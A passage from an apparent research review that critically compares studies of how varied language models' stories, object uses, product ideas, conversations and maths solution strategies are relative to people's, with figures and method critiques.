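The drop ratio is 7 to 9 percentage points higher for models, or between 3 and 23 times as high. The original wording, "7–9 higher drop ratio", gives no unit, so the range can be misread as a multiple. Neither the difference nor the multiple measures how many different plots there are, and the paper has no single multiple for that.

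### Two people for every prompt

In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) object that short segments can't capture a whole narrative. They also add a second human story for each prompt, a comparison the Sui Generis score lacks. They took 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, each with two popular stories of 200 to 300 words. The two writers posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither was likely to have copied the other. Ten models each wrote two stories per prompt.

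Judges saw three stories written for the same prompt and decided which of the last two was closer to the first in theme, events and outcome. Human judges were asked to ignore style, setting and names. Two people judged each of 100 sets and agreed on 86. When the first story was by a model, they picked another model's story over a person's 91% of the time. When the first story was by a person, they still picked the model's story 73% of the time, although there were only 11 such sets.

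An automatic method, which agreed with the human judgments 82% of the time, gave a similar result on a much larger scale. It found a person's story closer to another person's than to a model's only 31% of the time. The figure should be about half if models' stories were exactly as typical as people's. Thennal D K and Hatzel think that strong models write an average of the different stories people write from a prompt, so a model's story ends up closer to each person's story than those stories are to one another. For most models, the method judged two stories by the same model closer to each other than to the alternative story between 80% and 90% of the time.

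Much of this resemblance seems to depend on a shared premise. When the stories all answered the same prompt, an LLM judge found a model's story closer to a person's than to another model's in less than 4% of cases. In another test, where each of the three stories answered a different prompt, this rose to as much as 32%, so models' stories were still usually closer to each other. Some of the remaining resemblance may be stylistic, because the judge's instructions included tone and style.

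Thennal D K and Hatzel also asked the models directly for variety. The models took turns, and each one received all the earlier stories for that prompt, including those by other models, and the instruction "Try to make it as different from previous stories as possible." Stories by the same model became less alike, but the models' stories remained much more similar to one another than to people's stories. The researchers conclude that the instruction did little for overall diversity.

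Their test may have missed an improvement, because the judge only had to choose the closer of two stories, not record how close it was. If the models' stories became less alike but were still closer to each other than to people's stories, the judge's choices would be the same as before. The researchers also used their least accurate automatic judge for this test, a small model that matched people's judgments 77% of the time. A count of distinct plots before and after the instruction would be more informative.

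This study and *Narrative Flattening*, by Li and colleagues, both compare stages of OLMo's training. Of the three post-training stages that Thennal D K and Hatzel tested, the supervised stage produced stories that resembled one another least. Li and colleagues had a larger OLMo continue published stories. Its continuations moved between themes more evenly than the human originals did, by 8% for the base model and 15% after supervised training. After post-training, the continuations also had less conflict and surprise, and a narrower range of styles. Li and colleagues didn't compare plots, though, and flatter stories don't necessarily repeat one another.

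### Changing the country or the genre

*AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) gives a vivid example of a repeated plot. In January 2025, Rettberg and Wigers had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. The prompt was "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", with the nationality changed for each country.

The American stories are usually about a woman who leaves a stressful job in the city and returns to her small home town. The town is losing touch with its history, or a developer wants to demolish the old buildings. She organizes a festival or another community event, the town revives, and she stays. Fourteen of the 50 are titled "The Last Train Home". In a story for Ghana, young people have forgotten the village traditions because of their smartphones, and the heroine organizes a festival and teaches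 everyone the old dances. The Norwegian stories have fjords, and 20 are titled "The Whispering Pines".

By this account, changing the country changes the scenery, names and titles but keeps the plot. Rettberg read the American, Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli stories closely, sampled stories from many other countries, and found that the material began to repeat after about ten stories from each country. It is uncertain how widely the pattern holds, because nobody coded all 11,800 stories and the study doesn't report how many follow it.

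The amount of variety also depends on how much detail counts as part of the plot. In most Norwegian stories, a forest spirit warns the heroine that people and nature are out of balance, while the American stories have no supernatural elements. Some Indian heroines want to leave their village for an education, though many later return. In one Palestinian story, soldiers attack a group of young men, and the conflict is never resolved. A researcher who coded only "a community recovers its traditions" would count many of these stories as one plot, but would find several plots after also coding the obstacle and the kind of help the heroine receives.

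Rettberg and Wigers ask whether their prompt caused the similarity, and it may well have contributed. A request for "a Norwegian story" suggests national heritage as a theme, and human writers might also write about villages and grandmothers. There are no human answers to the prompt, but people do repeat this plot when they write to a formula. Rettberg and Wigers cite a *New York Times* analysis of 424 films from Hallmark, an American television channel known for its romances. The heroine returned to her home town in 40% of them. Norwegian folktales contrast more sharply, since their best-known hero leaves home, wins a princess and half a kingdom, and never goes back.

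Genre has received less attention. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) sorts the characters in models' and people's stories into types. When the prompt specified a genre, the models' stories had a similar mix of types to human ones, except that more of the models' characters had finished their own story by the end of the text. This suggests that detailed prompts may help a little, but stories with a human-like mix of character types can still repeat the same events.

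In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), Chinese models continued the openings of novels on a shared theme, five times each, and kept writing about a hero who sets out, conquers an enemy and triumphs. Many human adventure novels also have the same plot when described this abstractly. The test's similarity scores come from embeddings of individual words, so it is hard to distinguish repeated events from repeated vocabulary.

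Real requests can be much more specific than any of these. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes a user who asked for many versions of a story about two characters who want to "change history". The user supplied the characters' names and backstories, the main plot, and even a moment when someone buys a scarf. That left the model to invent mainly thoughts, feelings and dialogue, and it added quivering voices and narrowing eyes.

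## Product ideas and uses for everyday objects: comparison with people

Psychologists have long tested creativity by asking people for unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a shoe or a hammer. This test, the Alternative Uses Task, has given researchers thousands of human answers to compare with those of chat models, but they lack a similar collection for metaphors about time. Product ideas are also easy to collect from people. However, a hundred replies from one model are a different kind of sample from one reply each by a hundred people, so comparing them can be misleading.

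### Seven models and 102 people

The simplest way around this problem is to compare different people with different models. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) asked 102 people and seven models, each from a different company, to list uses for five objects. They embedded each list as a single text and measured the distance between lists. On average, two people's lists were 0.738 apart, while two models' lists were only 0.459 apart.

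The models' individual uses were about as original as people's. The average originality score, which measures how distant a use is in meaning from the object, was 0.711 for models and 0.696 for people. The gap in variety therefore doesn't come from models giving less original answers, although nobody rated whether the uses would work.

The models' uses were at first wordier than people's, which could also distort the result. Wenger and Kenett reworded the prompt until the lengths were about the same, and the distance between models hardly changed (0.427 before, 0.459 after). When they counted only single-word uses, the distances rose to 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, which halved the gap from 0.28 to 0.14. They treat this as confirmation, and a gap did remain, but phrasing may account for more of the original gap than they acknowledge.

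Wenger and Kenett also tried telling the models to be creative. In the strongest version, they asked for novel, original and bold answers and promised $200 for the highest score. This raised the distance between models from 0.459 to 0.576, which closed about two-fifths of the gap with people. They say the instructions did not substantially improve variety, which seems too pessimistic. An instruction to be "unoriginal, bland, and soulless" also raised the distance, to 0.492, so any unusual instruction might produce some of the gain.

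The human answers came from paid online workers, who might have used chatbots themselves. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 suspicious participants and compared the rest with answers that other researchers had collected in person, before chatbots were common. For object uses, the older answers were slightly more varied, so the true gap between people and models may be a little larger than measured. The published version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), keeps the main conclusion.

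### Crowding relative to people

Someone choosing a single model for a whole company needs a different comparison, between many replies from that model and the answers of many people. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, designed a measure for this. They start with crowding, κ, the average closeness of two answers to the same task on a scale from 0 to 1. People crowd too, because some tasks have obvious answers, so the measure divides the model's diversity by people's:

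ρ = (1 − κ for the model) ÷ (1 − κ for people)

A value of 1 means the model's answers are no more crowded than people's. A value of 0.5 means they are half as diverse as people's.

Azad and Baten tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on object uses, very short stories and advertising slogans, with 50 separate replies per prompt. They compared the replies with 3,047 ideas from 109 people for using five objects, 87 human stories from Reddit, and slogans for a new smartphone that they collected themselves from 95 people. Measured with embeddings, all nine combinations of model and task fell below 1, and the lowest was 0.18, for GPT-5.4's slogans.

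The sampling somewhat favours people. Each person could suggest up to six uses for an object, and the program picked one at random. The models gave one use per fresh conversation, so the program compared their first ideas with a mixture of people's earlier and later ones. If people also begin with the obvious uses, this difference explains part of the gap. The study did not match the uses for length or quality either. People's uses had a median length of three to five words, while the models could write a full sentence.

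### Sorting uses into concepts

Azad and Baten sorted the answers for each object into concept groups to see whether the models repeated uses or only phrasing. For each answer in turn, a program found the ten most similar existing concepts, and an LLM judge decided whether the answer was an obvious rephrasing of one of them or a new concept. With these groups, κ is the collision probability, the chance that two answers propose the same use.

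| Source of the uses | Average similarity of two uses | ρ by embeddings | ρ by concept | Collision probability by concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.94 | at least 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.87 | at least 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.72 | at least 28% |

The last column follows from the formula, because a model's collision probability can't be lower than 1 − ρ. All three models still repeat themselves more than people do, and they rank in the same order on both measures.

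The two versions of ρ have different scales, so Gemini's rise from 0.65 to 0.94 in the table doesn't show that most of the gap was wording. The concept version compares the chances that two answers *differ*, which are high for both people and models when there are hundreds of possible uses. If two people proposed the same use 5% of the time, Gemini's 0.94 would mean that its answers match 11% of the time, and Claude's 0.72 would mean 32%, over six times the human rate. A ratio of the chances that two answers match would show the repetition more clearly.

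The sorting also has weaknesses. The judge merges only obvious rephrasings, so the groups are narrow. Broader groups would give more collisions for both people and models. The judge sees only ten concepts, which the program chooses using embeddings, so a person who describes a familiar use in unfamiliar words might get a new group. That would make people look more varied than they are.

Azad and Baten had GPT-5.4 summarize each story's plot in one sentence, then compared the summaries. The models' ρ rose from 0.37–0.49 to 0.51–0.59. Prose style thus explains some of the shortfall, but less than a quarter of it for each model.

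They also estimate what crowding costs users. In their formula, the share of an idea's distinctiveness that a user loses when X other people use the same model is

1 − exp(−XΔ)

where Δ is the model's κ minus people's. For Gemini's object uses, Δ by embeddings is 0.142, so ten other users would destroy 76% of the distinctiveness. This treats a difference in similarity scores as if it were a chance of duplication. The concept groups do give a chance of duplication, and with them Δ is at most 0.062 and the loss at most 46%. The formula also makes the loss approach 100% for any model with a positive Δ if enough people use it, so the warning about mass adoption is partly an assumption.

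Changing the prompt narrowed the gap considerably. Azad and Baten gave the models 32 personality profiles, covering every combination of high and low on five traits. The profiles raised ρ in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, the exception being GPT-5.4's object uses. ρ rose from 0.31 to 0.74 for Claude's object uses and from 0.18 to 0.93 for GPT-5.4's slogans. Claude's slogans reached 0.96, statistically indistinguishable from people's. These results come from embeddings, so some of the gain may be in style rather than ideas, as with the persona jokes.

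### Within a session and between sessions

Deng and colleagues asked for fitness product ideas and relied less on embeddings, instead sorting the ideas into categories by context, need and form. They recruited 121 people and excluded those who spent more than a tenth of the time away from the survey, in case they were consulting a chatbot. The remaining 99 each gave ten ideas, one after another. GPT-4o did the same in 99 separate sessions, with its earlier ideas from that session visible. People's 990 ideas covered 208 combinations of categories, and the model's covered 89.

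Deng and colleagues propose two reasons for such repetition. The first is that a model learns from everyone's writing at once, so each new session draws on the same pooled distribution. People, by contrast, each know a small and unusual part of what humanity knows, so a birdwatcher and a software engineer start from different knowledge. The second is fixation, a term from psychology for the way early ideas constrain later ones. A model that begins with a wearable sensor may keep adding sensors to its later ideas.

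To isolate the first effect, Deng and colleagues looked only at first ideas. Ten people's first ideas covered 14.3 of the 28 categories on average, while those from ten GPT-4o sessions covered 8.7. This comparison also answers the objection to Azad and Baten's sampling, since the people and GPT-4o were both giving their first ideas. It doesn't show that pooling is the cause, because post-training that favours one popular answer would have the same effect, and Deng and colleagues didn't test any base models.

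The study measured fixation by how quickly each session added new categories. People and GPT-4o were almost identical, at 1.020 and 1.023 new categories per idea, where the maximum is 3. By this measure, one GPT-4o session is about as varied as one person, and almost all of the gap between people and GPT-4o arises because each new person is someone different, while each new session uses the same model. Comparing one model with many people is fair for judging what a firm gets from 99 sessions, but would be misleading as evidence that the model has a narrower imagination than a typical person.

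The same figures cast doubt on whether fixation, where earlier ideas narrow later ones, describes the model well. A first idea covers three categories, so at 1.02 new categories per idea, a session reaches about 12 by its tenth idea. Ten GPT-4o ideas from separate sessions, where the model couldn't see earlier ideas, covered only 8.7. Seeing its earlier ideas seems to have made the model more varied, presumably because it avoided repeating them. People show the opposite pattern, since one person's ten ideas covered about 12 categories and ten people's first ideas covered 14.3. The model may still vary less than it could within a session, but a low rate of new categories doesn't prove that the early ideas are the cause.

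### Ordinary personas and step-by-step prompts

Both remedies Deng and colleagues tested had precedents. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024), Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch tried many prompts for product ideas and compared the results by embedding similarity. According to Deng and colleagues, the largest gains came from personas, such as Steve Jobs, and from step-by-step prompts, in which the model lists short titles, revises them to be bolder and more different, and then writes them out. The comparison was empirical and left open why these prompts worked, which personas were best, and whether combining the two methods would increase diversity further. Deng and colleagues knew of no earlier study in which a model had exceeded people in diversity.

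The first comparison was between two sets of personas. One was 99 fitness entrepreneurs, such as the founders of Peloton and Fitbit. The other was a random draw from a public collection of invented people, including a college student who enjoys Zumba and a retired politician who campaigned for library funding. The entrepreneurs raised the number of combinations from 89 to 164. The ordinary personas raised it to 208, the same as the human figure, and their first ideas covered about as many categories as people's did. Within each session, though, ordinary personas added new categories more slowly (0.875 per idea), as one might expect of characters with settled interests.

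The table shows the results with the step-by-step prompt added. It gives the number of combinations for 83 people or sessions, because only 83 people completed that version properly.

| Source of the ideas | Plain request, one idea at a time | Step by step, ten ideas at once | One at a time, then revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 196 | 184 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 152 | 103 |
| GPT-4o with ordinary personas | 190 | 240 | 203 |

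When given both personas and steps, GPT-4o produced 22% more combinations than people. People produced slightly fewer combinations when given the steps. Two newer models did as well as GPT-4o. With 99 sessions each, GPT-5.6 Sol produced 263 combinations and Gemini 3.1 Pro 274, against 208 for people.

The right-hand column shows that the result depends heavily on the format. When the model first gave its ideas one at a time and then revised them, personas with steps produced 203 combinations, barely more than the human 196. In smaller groups of ten sessions, the revision made no significant difference to the number of combinations. Because the model never wrote ten ideas at once without an instruction to make them different, the experiment can't separate the effect of the list from the effect of the steps.

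It is safer to describe GPT-4o's ideas as about as diverse as people's than as more diverse, because the result also depends on the measure. A count of distinct combinations gives a combination that appears once as much weight as one that appears fifty times. Labelling errors can also raise the count, and two LLM judges agreed on only about 77% of labels. GPT-4o's lead was small when diversity was measured as the average number of dimensions, out of three, on which two ideas differ (2.51 against 2.43). People were ahead on an embedding measure of collective diversity (11.6 against 10.1), although Deng and colleagues argue that this measure exaggerates the variety of human ideas.

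Deng and colleagues didn't measure whether the additional ideas were any good. Other work suggests that variety can increase without much loss of quality. In *Anchorless Diversification*, three models did the same kinds of task as in Azad and Baten's study, with one added instruction to give a response unlike others the prompt might produce. The average embedding distance rose by 0.04 to 0.06, and automatic quality scores rose by 0.25 to 0.38 standard deviations. For slogans, however, the quality score was higher when a slogan used phrases that others didn't, which is closer to variety than to quality. The study had no human answers for comparison.

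Different models may also give similar ideas even with a better prompt. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested prompts meant to counter fixation. Some produced rarer and more novel ideas, but models from different companies still proposed similar solutions, mostly digital ones. Schaeffer and colleagues had found much the same with their poet persona. However, all their sessions shared that persona, while 99 different personas give the sessions different starting points.

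### Models in conversation

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, tested whether models produce more varied ideas when they talk to each other. In three runs for each of five models, three copies of the model talked for 1,000 rounds with no assigned topic. The models kept using new words, but the meaning of the conversation, as measured by embeddings, soon stopped changing. On average, the embedding distance between the second half of a conversation and its first ten rounds was only 0.192.

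The contrast between words and meaning is less striking than it sounds. Kong and colleagues measured wording with a running count of different words, which can never fall, and meaning by distance from the start of the conversation, which can level off without the conversation becoming narrower. The Vendi score is a better test because it estimates how many distinct meanings a passage contains relative to its length. It fell by only 0.020 between the early and late parts of the conversations.

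Kong and colleagues compared the models with Reddit discussions on the same topics, using equal amounts of text. The Reddit threads moved 0.140 further from their starting points, and their Vendi score was 0.313 higher. That difference is about 15 times the decline within the models' own conversations, so those conversations appear to have been narrow almost from the beginning and then narrowed slightly. The comparison again favors humans, because a Reddit thread brings together different people who can read the news between posts, while the models were copies of one another with only their own conversation to draw on. A better comparison would use three people talking without access to outside information.

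Kong and colleagues tried 13 remedies, including mixing models from different companies, assigning personas, asking directly for diversity, and using more or fewer participants. None reliably broadened the conversation. With only three runs per condition and a strict correction for multiple tests, the experiment could have missed moderate gains. Training a model to be diverse did make separate conversations differ more from each other, but only because each one degenerated into its own repetitive nonsense.

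Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the vocabulary of Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, 36-fold, while its embedding distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Kong and colleagues call this the clearest example of wording becoming more varied without meaning doing the same. But the result may just reflect garbled text. When Deng and colleagues ran GPT-4o at temperature 2, much of the output was too garbled to categorize, and garbled passages are likely to have similar embeddings.

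Researchers disagree about whether conversation itself causes the narrowing. Kong and colleagues found that a single model reading only its own output levelled off similarly, and they suspect that models generally tend to repeat what is already in their context. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied groups of models that generated ideas together and mainly blame how the groups were organized. Groups led by an authority figure produced less varied ideas than groups of juniors, and ideas converged sooner when everyone could talk to everyone. Both accounts could be right, since poor organization can add to a tendency each model already has. Either one is a reason for someone who wants many ideas to let the models work separately before they see each other's suggestions.

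### Model releases from 2023 to 2026

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), a group at Duke University that includes Wenger, found that different companies' newer models give more similar answers than their older ones did. They put ten objects and 100 of the Infinity-Chat requests to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They sorted the models into nine successive periods and measured the distance between answers by different companies' models within each period. The distance fell from about 0.50 to just below 0.40 for object uses, but only from about 0.34 to 0.32 for the Infinity-Chat requests.

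To check that no company dominated the result, Patel and colleagues repeatedly drew one model per company for each period, and the trend was downward in all 1,000 draws. The trend therefore hardly depends on which model is drawn from each company. The draws didn't test whether the trend would hold for other objects, because they all used the same ten. The mix of companies also changed as new ones entered the market, and, as Patel and colleagues acknowledge, some may have trained their models on the output of others.

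List length is the more serious problem for the larger of the two declines. Patel and colleagues embedded each model's whole list of uses as one text without controlling for its length. Two lists of twenty uses tend to be closer together than two lists of five, because differences between individual uses average out. If newer models write longer lists, the distance would fall even if their ideas were no more alike. Counting how many uses two lists share, relative to their length, would show whether the ideas had become more alike.

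This study included no people, but Wenger and Kenett used the same embedding model, so their results allow a rough comparison. Responses from their models, all from 2024 or earlier, were 0.459 apart, which fits the trend, while responses from their human participants were 0.738 apart. The objects, prompts and text processing differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, even in the period when model responses varied most, they were about 0.50 apart, well below the human figure.

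Patel and colleagues write that models are "becoming less creative", which goes beyond their evidence. They asked each model each question only once, so they measured how similar different companies' models are to one another, not how original any answer is or how often a model repeats itself. In *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, Haase, Hanel and Polkutta (2025) scored the creative performance of 14 models and found no sign of improvement over 18 to 24 months, which suggests a plateau rather than a decline.

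Results for repetition within a single model are mixed. Deng and colleagues say that first ideas are getting narrower as models advance. GPT-5.6 Sol's were much narrower than GPT-4o's, covering 4.2 categories across ten sessions against 8.7, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's covered 9.1, slightly more than GPT-4o's. Over all ten ideas per session, both newer models produced fewer combinations than GPT-4o under the plain request (68 and 63, against 89). Ordinary personas raised their counts to 198 and 215, close to the 208 that people produced.

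## Solution strategies in mathematics: many write-ups of the same method

A math competition problem has one correct answer, but people often find several ways to reach it. *Beyond Accuracy* gives the example of a child with two red, three blue and four green cubes who builds towers eight cubes high and leaves one cube out. The task is to count the different towers the child can build.

One method splits the towers by the colour of the leftover cube:

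- Red left out: 8! ÷ (1! × 3! × 4!) = 280 towers.
- Blue left out: 8! ÷ (2! × 2! × 4!) = 420 towers.
- Green left out: 8! ÷ (2! × 3! × 3!) = 560 towers.

The total is 1,260. The other method puts the leftover cube on top of each eight-cube tower, making an arrangement of all nine cubes. Removing the top cube gives the original tower back, so the number of towers equals the number of arrangements, 9! ÷ (2! × 3! × 4!), which is also 1,260. The page *2019 AMC 10A Problems/Problem 17* on Art of Problem Solving's competition mathematics wiki labels this solution "Clever Bijection" (a bijection is a one-to-one matching).

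A solution that starts with the green cubes, or writes the three cases as terms of a polynomial, is still the same case count reworded, because it splits the towers by what is missing and adds up the cases. The matching doesn't need that split. *Beyond Accuracy* therefore treats two solutions as the same strategy if they share the decisive step, however different the algebra looks.

That rule can be disputed. GPT-5.4 counted all 6,561 three-coloured towers of height eight, subtracted those with too many cubes of one colour, and added back those it had subtracted twice. The study classed this as another version of the case count. Many teachers would call it a separate technique, and it could well count as a different approach under Lee and colleagues' definition.

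### Four models and 217 human strategies

The study used 80 problems from the AMC and AIME, American competitions for school students. The researchers sorted the solutions posted on Art of Problem Solving into 217 strategy families, an average of 2.7 per problem. They then gave each problem to four models current in early 2026, asking once for a solution and once for "MULTIPLE DISTINCT strategies". In the second prompt, they explained that changes in algebra, order or detail didn't count as distinct strategies.

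| Model | Correct, one solution requested | Correct, several requested | Distinct valid strategies | Of these, in the human set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 184 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.8% | 96.2% | 152 | 128 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 97.5% | 151 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 86.2% | 110 | 100 |

Models that solved nearly every problem gave only 50% to 85% as many strategies as the human set contains. The shortfall was largest in geometry and number theory, while Gemini had no shortfall in probability.

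Only valid solutions count, so the totals depend on accuracy as well as on ideas. This matters most for Claude, whose accuracy in geometry fell from 100% to 75% when the prompt asked for several strategies. In one printed reply, it found the correct area of a hexagon, 15√3/32, but failed to verify it and settled on 3√3/8. It received no credit for the workable method it had found. The study presents this as a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning, but the final answer is wrong.

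### Strategies repeated within one reply

The models offered more strategies than the table shows. The researchers coded 924, and the distinct valid ones add up to 597. The other 327, or 35%, were invalid or repeated a method already in the same reply.

*Beyond Accuracy* doesn't say how many strategies were repeats, but its reliability figures allow an estimate. Two language models coded every strategy and agreed on its validity 93.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.65. Those figures are consistent with about a tenth of the strategies being invalid. That would leave roughly 235 repeats, a quarter of the strategies the models had offered as distinct. This rough estimate assumes that the 924 don't include the repeat runs described below.

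On the same assumption, the average reply offered 2.9 strategies. At that number, the models could match the human average of 2.7 only if almost every strategy was correct and distinct. The prompt didn't ask for a particular number, and a request for six strategies might have produced more distinct ones or just more repeats.

The coding is also open to question. When human coders reviewed strategies on which both models had agreed, they chose the same label 84.7% of the time, even though these should have been the easier cases. A printed example shows how errors can inflate the count. GPT-5.4 found the area of the hexagon in two ways, once by cutting three corners off a triangle and once by adding three small triangles to a central one. Both coders labeled the first solution "geometric decomposition" and the second "geometric transformation". But the second solution doesn't transform anything,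 and the study's description of decomposition includes that same sum of four triangles, so the coders seem to have counted one strategy as two.

### Many solvers against one reply

The human figure pools the work of everyone who posted a solution, while each model had one attempt per problem. Wiki contributors can read the existing solutions before adding their own, so they have a reason to post only something different. No single person in the comparison had to come up with 2.7 strategies per problem, and nobody knows how many a strong contestant would give if asked for several.

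The four models together, however, found 175 of the 217 human strategies and 50 valid ones outside the human set, for a total of 225.

| Field | Human strategies | Found by at least one model | New from the models | Models' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 37 | 36 | 3 | 39 |
| Combinatorics | 43 | 32 | 20 | 52 |
| Geometry | 53 | 38 | 7 | 45 |
| Number theory | 45 | 37 | 4 | 41 |
| Probability | 39 | 32 | 16 | 48 |
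| All | 217 | 175 | 50 | 225 |

Four models with one reply each produced slightly more strategies overall than the whole human collection, though not the same ones. They still produced fewer in geometry and number theory. This comparison isn't quite fair either, since four models from four companies aren't much like an unknown number of people, but it weakens the claim that the models have a narrower range overall.

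The human collection is also incomplete. It contains only one strategy family for 13 of the 80 problems, and 15 of the models' 50 new strategies were for those 13. Some strategies may therefore appear new only because nobody had posted a second solution.

To see whether one attempt was too few, the researchers ran the same prompt twice more on 20 problems for which people had posted a total of 55 strategies. Gemini's coverage of those strategies rose from 35 to 37 and then 39, or 71%. DeepSeek gained more, going from 28 to 36 and then 38, while GPT-5.4 ended at 35 and Claude at 30. The study describes this as a persistent gap with diminishing returns, which is right for the strategies people had posted. But when strategies outside the human set are included, Gemini produced 54 over the three runs, almost as many as people did.

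Three runs are too few to show where the curve flattens. Each run also started fresh, so a model couldn't see what it had already proposed. Showing the model every earlier solution and asking for another would be closer to the wiki, but nobody tried this.

*Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) doesn't pool solutions but pairs one human solution with one model solution for each of 4,895 problems. It reports that people and models choose systematically different strategies. One solution from each can't show whether people or models use a wider range of strategies, but a difference in preferences would help explain why the models in *Beyond Accuracy* missed 42 human strategies while finding 50 others.

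### New methods and doubtful ones

Some of the 50 additions are clearly different methods. In one problem, Jerry tosses a coin eight times, moving one step right for heads and one step left for tails, and the solver must find the probability that he reaches position 4 at some point. The posted solutions mostly sort the sequences into cases. Gemini instead used the reflection principle. If a path touches 4 and ends below it, reflecting the part after the first touch gives a path that ends above 4, so as many touching paths end below 4 as above it. Nine paths end above 4 and 28 end exactly there, so 2 × 9 + 28 = 46 of the 256 paths touch 4. The reflection principle is a textbook technique, so it is new only in that nobody had posted it for this problem.

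Another addition is more doubtful because it relies on the same fact as a posted solution. The problem asks for the largest set of numbers from 1 to 25 in which no member is the sum of two others or twice another. If the smallest member is *a*, then x and x + *a* can't both belong to the set. The posted solution shifts the set up by *a* and counts how many numbers the set and its shifted copy need. Gemini arranged the numbers from *a* to 25 in chains with steps of *a* and observed that neighbours in a chain can't both be members. Both arguments give a maximum of 13.

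The two coding models disagreed about whether Gemini's version was new, and the human coders decided it was. They explained that it resembles the posted solution but "generally indicates a higher degree of mathematical creativity". Creativity isn't part of the study's definition of a strategy, so the coders seem to have rewarded elegance.

### How often a model returns to one method

*Beyond Accuracy* asked for a single solution only once per problem, so it can't show how concentrated a model's ordinary answers are. *Mitigating Strategy-Selection Bias in Reasoning for More Effective Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports an older experiment that can, in which GPT-4o-mini solved each of several AIME problems 500 times. The most common strategy often accounted for more than twice as many solutions as all the others combined. In those cases, two random solutions to the same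 problem would share a strategy at least 44% of the time.

The result comes from a small chat model that is well out of date. The charts in the main text cover only three of the problems, and further results are in an appendix. Wu and colleagues grouped the solutions with a stronger language model, and separately by embeddings, but they report no check of either grouping against human labels.

Wu and colleagues also call any large departure from an even split a bias, because a solver without preferences would use every strategy equally often. But there is no clear reason to treat that as the ideal. People ask for a joke partly to be surprised, but they usually ask for a solution to get the answer, so it is sensible to prefer the shortest reliable method. Wu and colleagues' own analysis supports this, showing that a preference for simple strategies improves results and that concentrating on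 one strategy does harm when that strategy is long and error-prone.

Many math problems don't have several distinct solution methods. To estimate how many do, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 propose four approaches to each problem, checked whether a small model could reach the answer with them, and kept the problems with at least three distinct approaches that worked. This left only 0.7% of the problems in GSM8K (school word problems), 33% in MATH (harder competition problems), and 49% in OlympiadBench (harder still). A model that solves a GSM8K problem the same way every time may have no reasonable alternative.

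### Paraphrases that look like new methods

Lee and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the usual diversity measures can detect a change of method. One of their printed examples shows why this is difficult. A triangle has sides of 9, 12 and 15, and the task is to find the length of the line that bisects one of its angles. A base model produced six correct solutions. All six first show that the line cuts the opposite side into pieces of 5 and 4. After that, four use a standard formula for the length, one uses Stewart's theorem and one uses the law of cosines. (Two of the four also put the triangle's right angle in the wrong corner, which did no harm because they never used it.)

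When the six solutions are grouped by method, their collision probability is 0.40 and their effective number is about 2.4. Their texts differ in headings, letters for the unknown and amount of explanation, but all six share an opening that makes different methods look alike. Lee and colleagues call this shared material scaffolding. In their set of problems, a median of 61% of a solution's words also occurred in the other correct solutions.

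Even people find it harder to tell methods apart in some fields than in others. Lee and colleagues checked their judge on 80 pairs of solutions, each annotated by two people. Annotators agreed on 91% of the pairs in algebra, but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability. *Beyond Accuracy* found its largest shortfall and most of its new strategies in these last fields, so those findings depend on distinctions that people often draw differently.

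Lee and colleagues then had each solution reworded without changing its method. The lighter rewording changed only local details, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0. After it, two solutions with the *same* method scored as less similar than unaltered solutions with *different* methods, both on shared word pairs and on embedding similarity. A heavier rewording that also changed the whole layout made little further difference. Embeddings had a similar weakness with metaphors about time, but it is clearer in mathematics because the rewritten equation means exactly the same thing.

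### Telling two methods from three

A harder test compared pairs of sets, each containing four solutions. An LLM judge had found one more approach in one set than in the other, and a diversity measure passed if it scored that set higher. Guessing would succeed half the time. Lee and colleagues tried five measures, including two designed for mathematics. One counts distinct equations, and the other breaks each solution into steps and compares those.

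All five measures did reasonably well at telling one approach from two, but much worse at telling two from three or three from four. Lee and colleagues conclude that the measures detect only coarse differences.

Some of that drop comes from arithmetic, at least for measures that average over pairs. Four solutions make six pairs. All six pairs share an approach if there is only one approach, two do if the solutions split evenly between two approaches, one does if there are three, and none do if there are four. The number of matching pairs therefore changes four times as much in the easy comparison as in either of the hard ones, so even a fairly good measure of distance between two solutions would do worse on the hard ones.

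When Lee and colleagues compared single pairs directly, the measures performed about as well as in the easy comparison. Of the three measures, plain word overlap was the best for two of the three models that wrote the solutions, and embedding similarity was the worst for all three models. So the measures carry some information about method, but not enough to infer an extra strategy from a small rise in average distance.

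### Rewarding variety during training

Developers train models for mathematics partly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This tends to make the model's solutions less varied, so some researchers add a bonus for correct solutions that differ from the others in the batch. Lee and colleagues tested bonuses for varied embeddings, wording and equations on the Qwen2.5 base models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

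They measured the expected number of approaches among 16 correct solutions. A judge first sorts a larger pool of M correct solutions, of which nᵢ use approach i. The chance that a random draw of 16 misses approach i is the number of ways to draw 16 from the others divided by the number of ways to draw 16 from the pool, so

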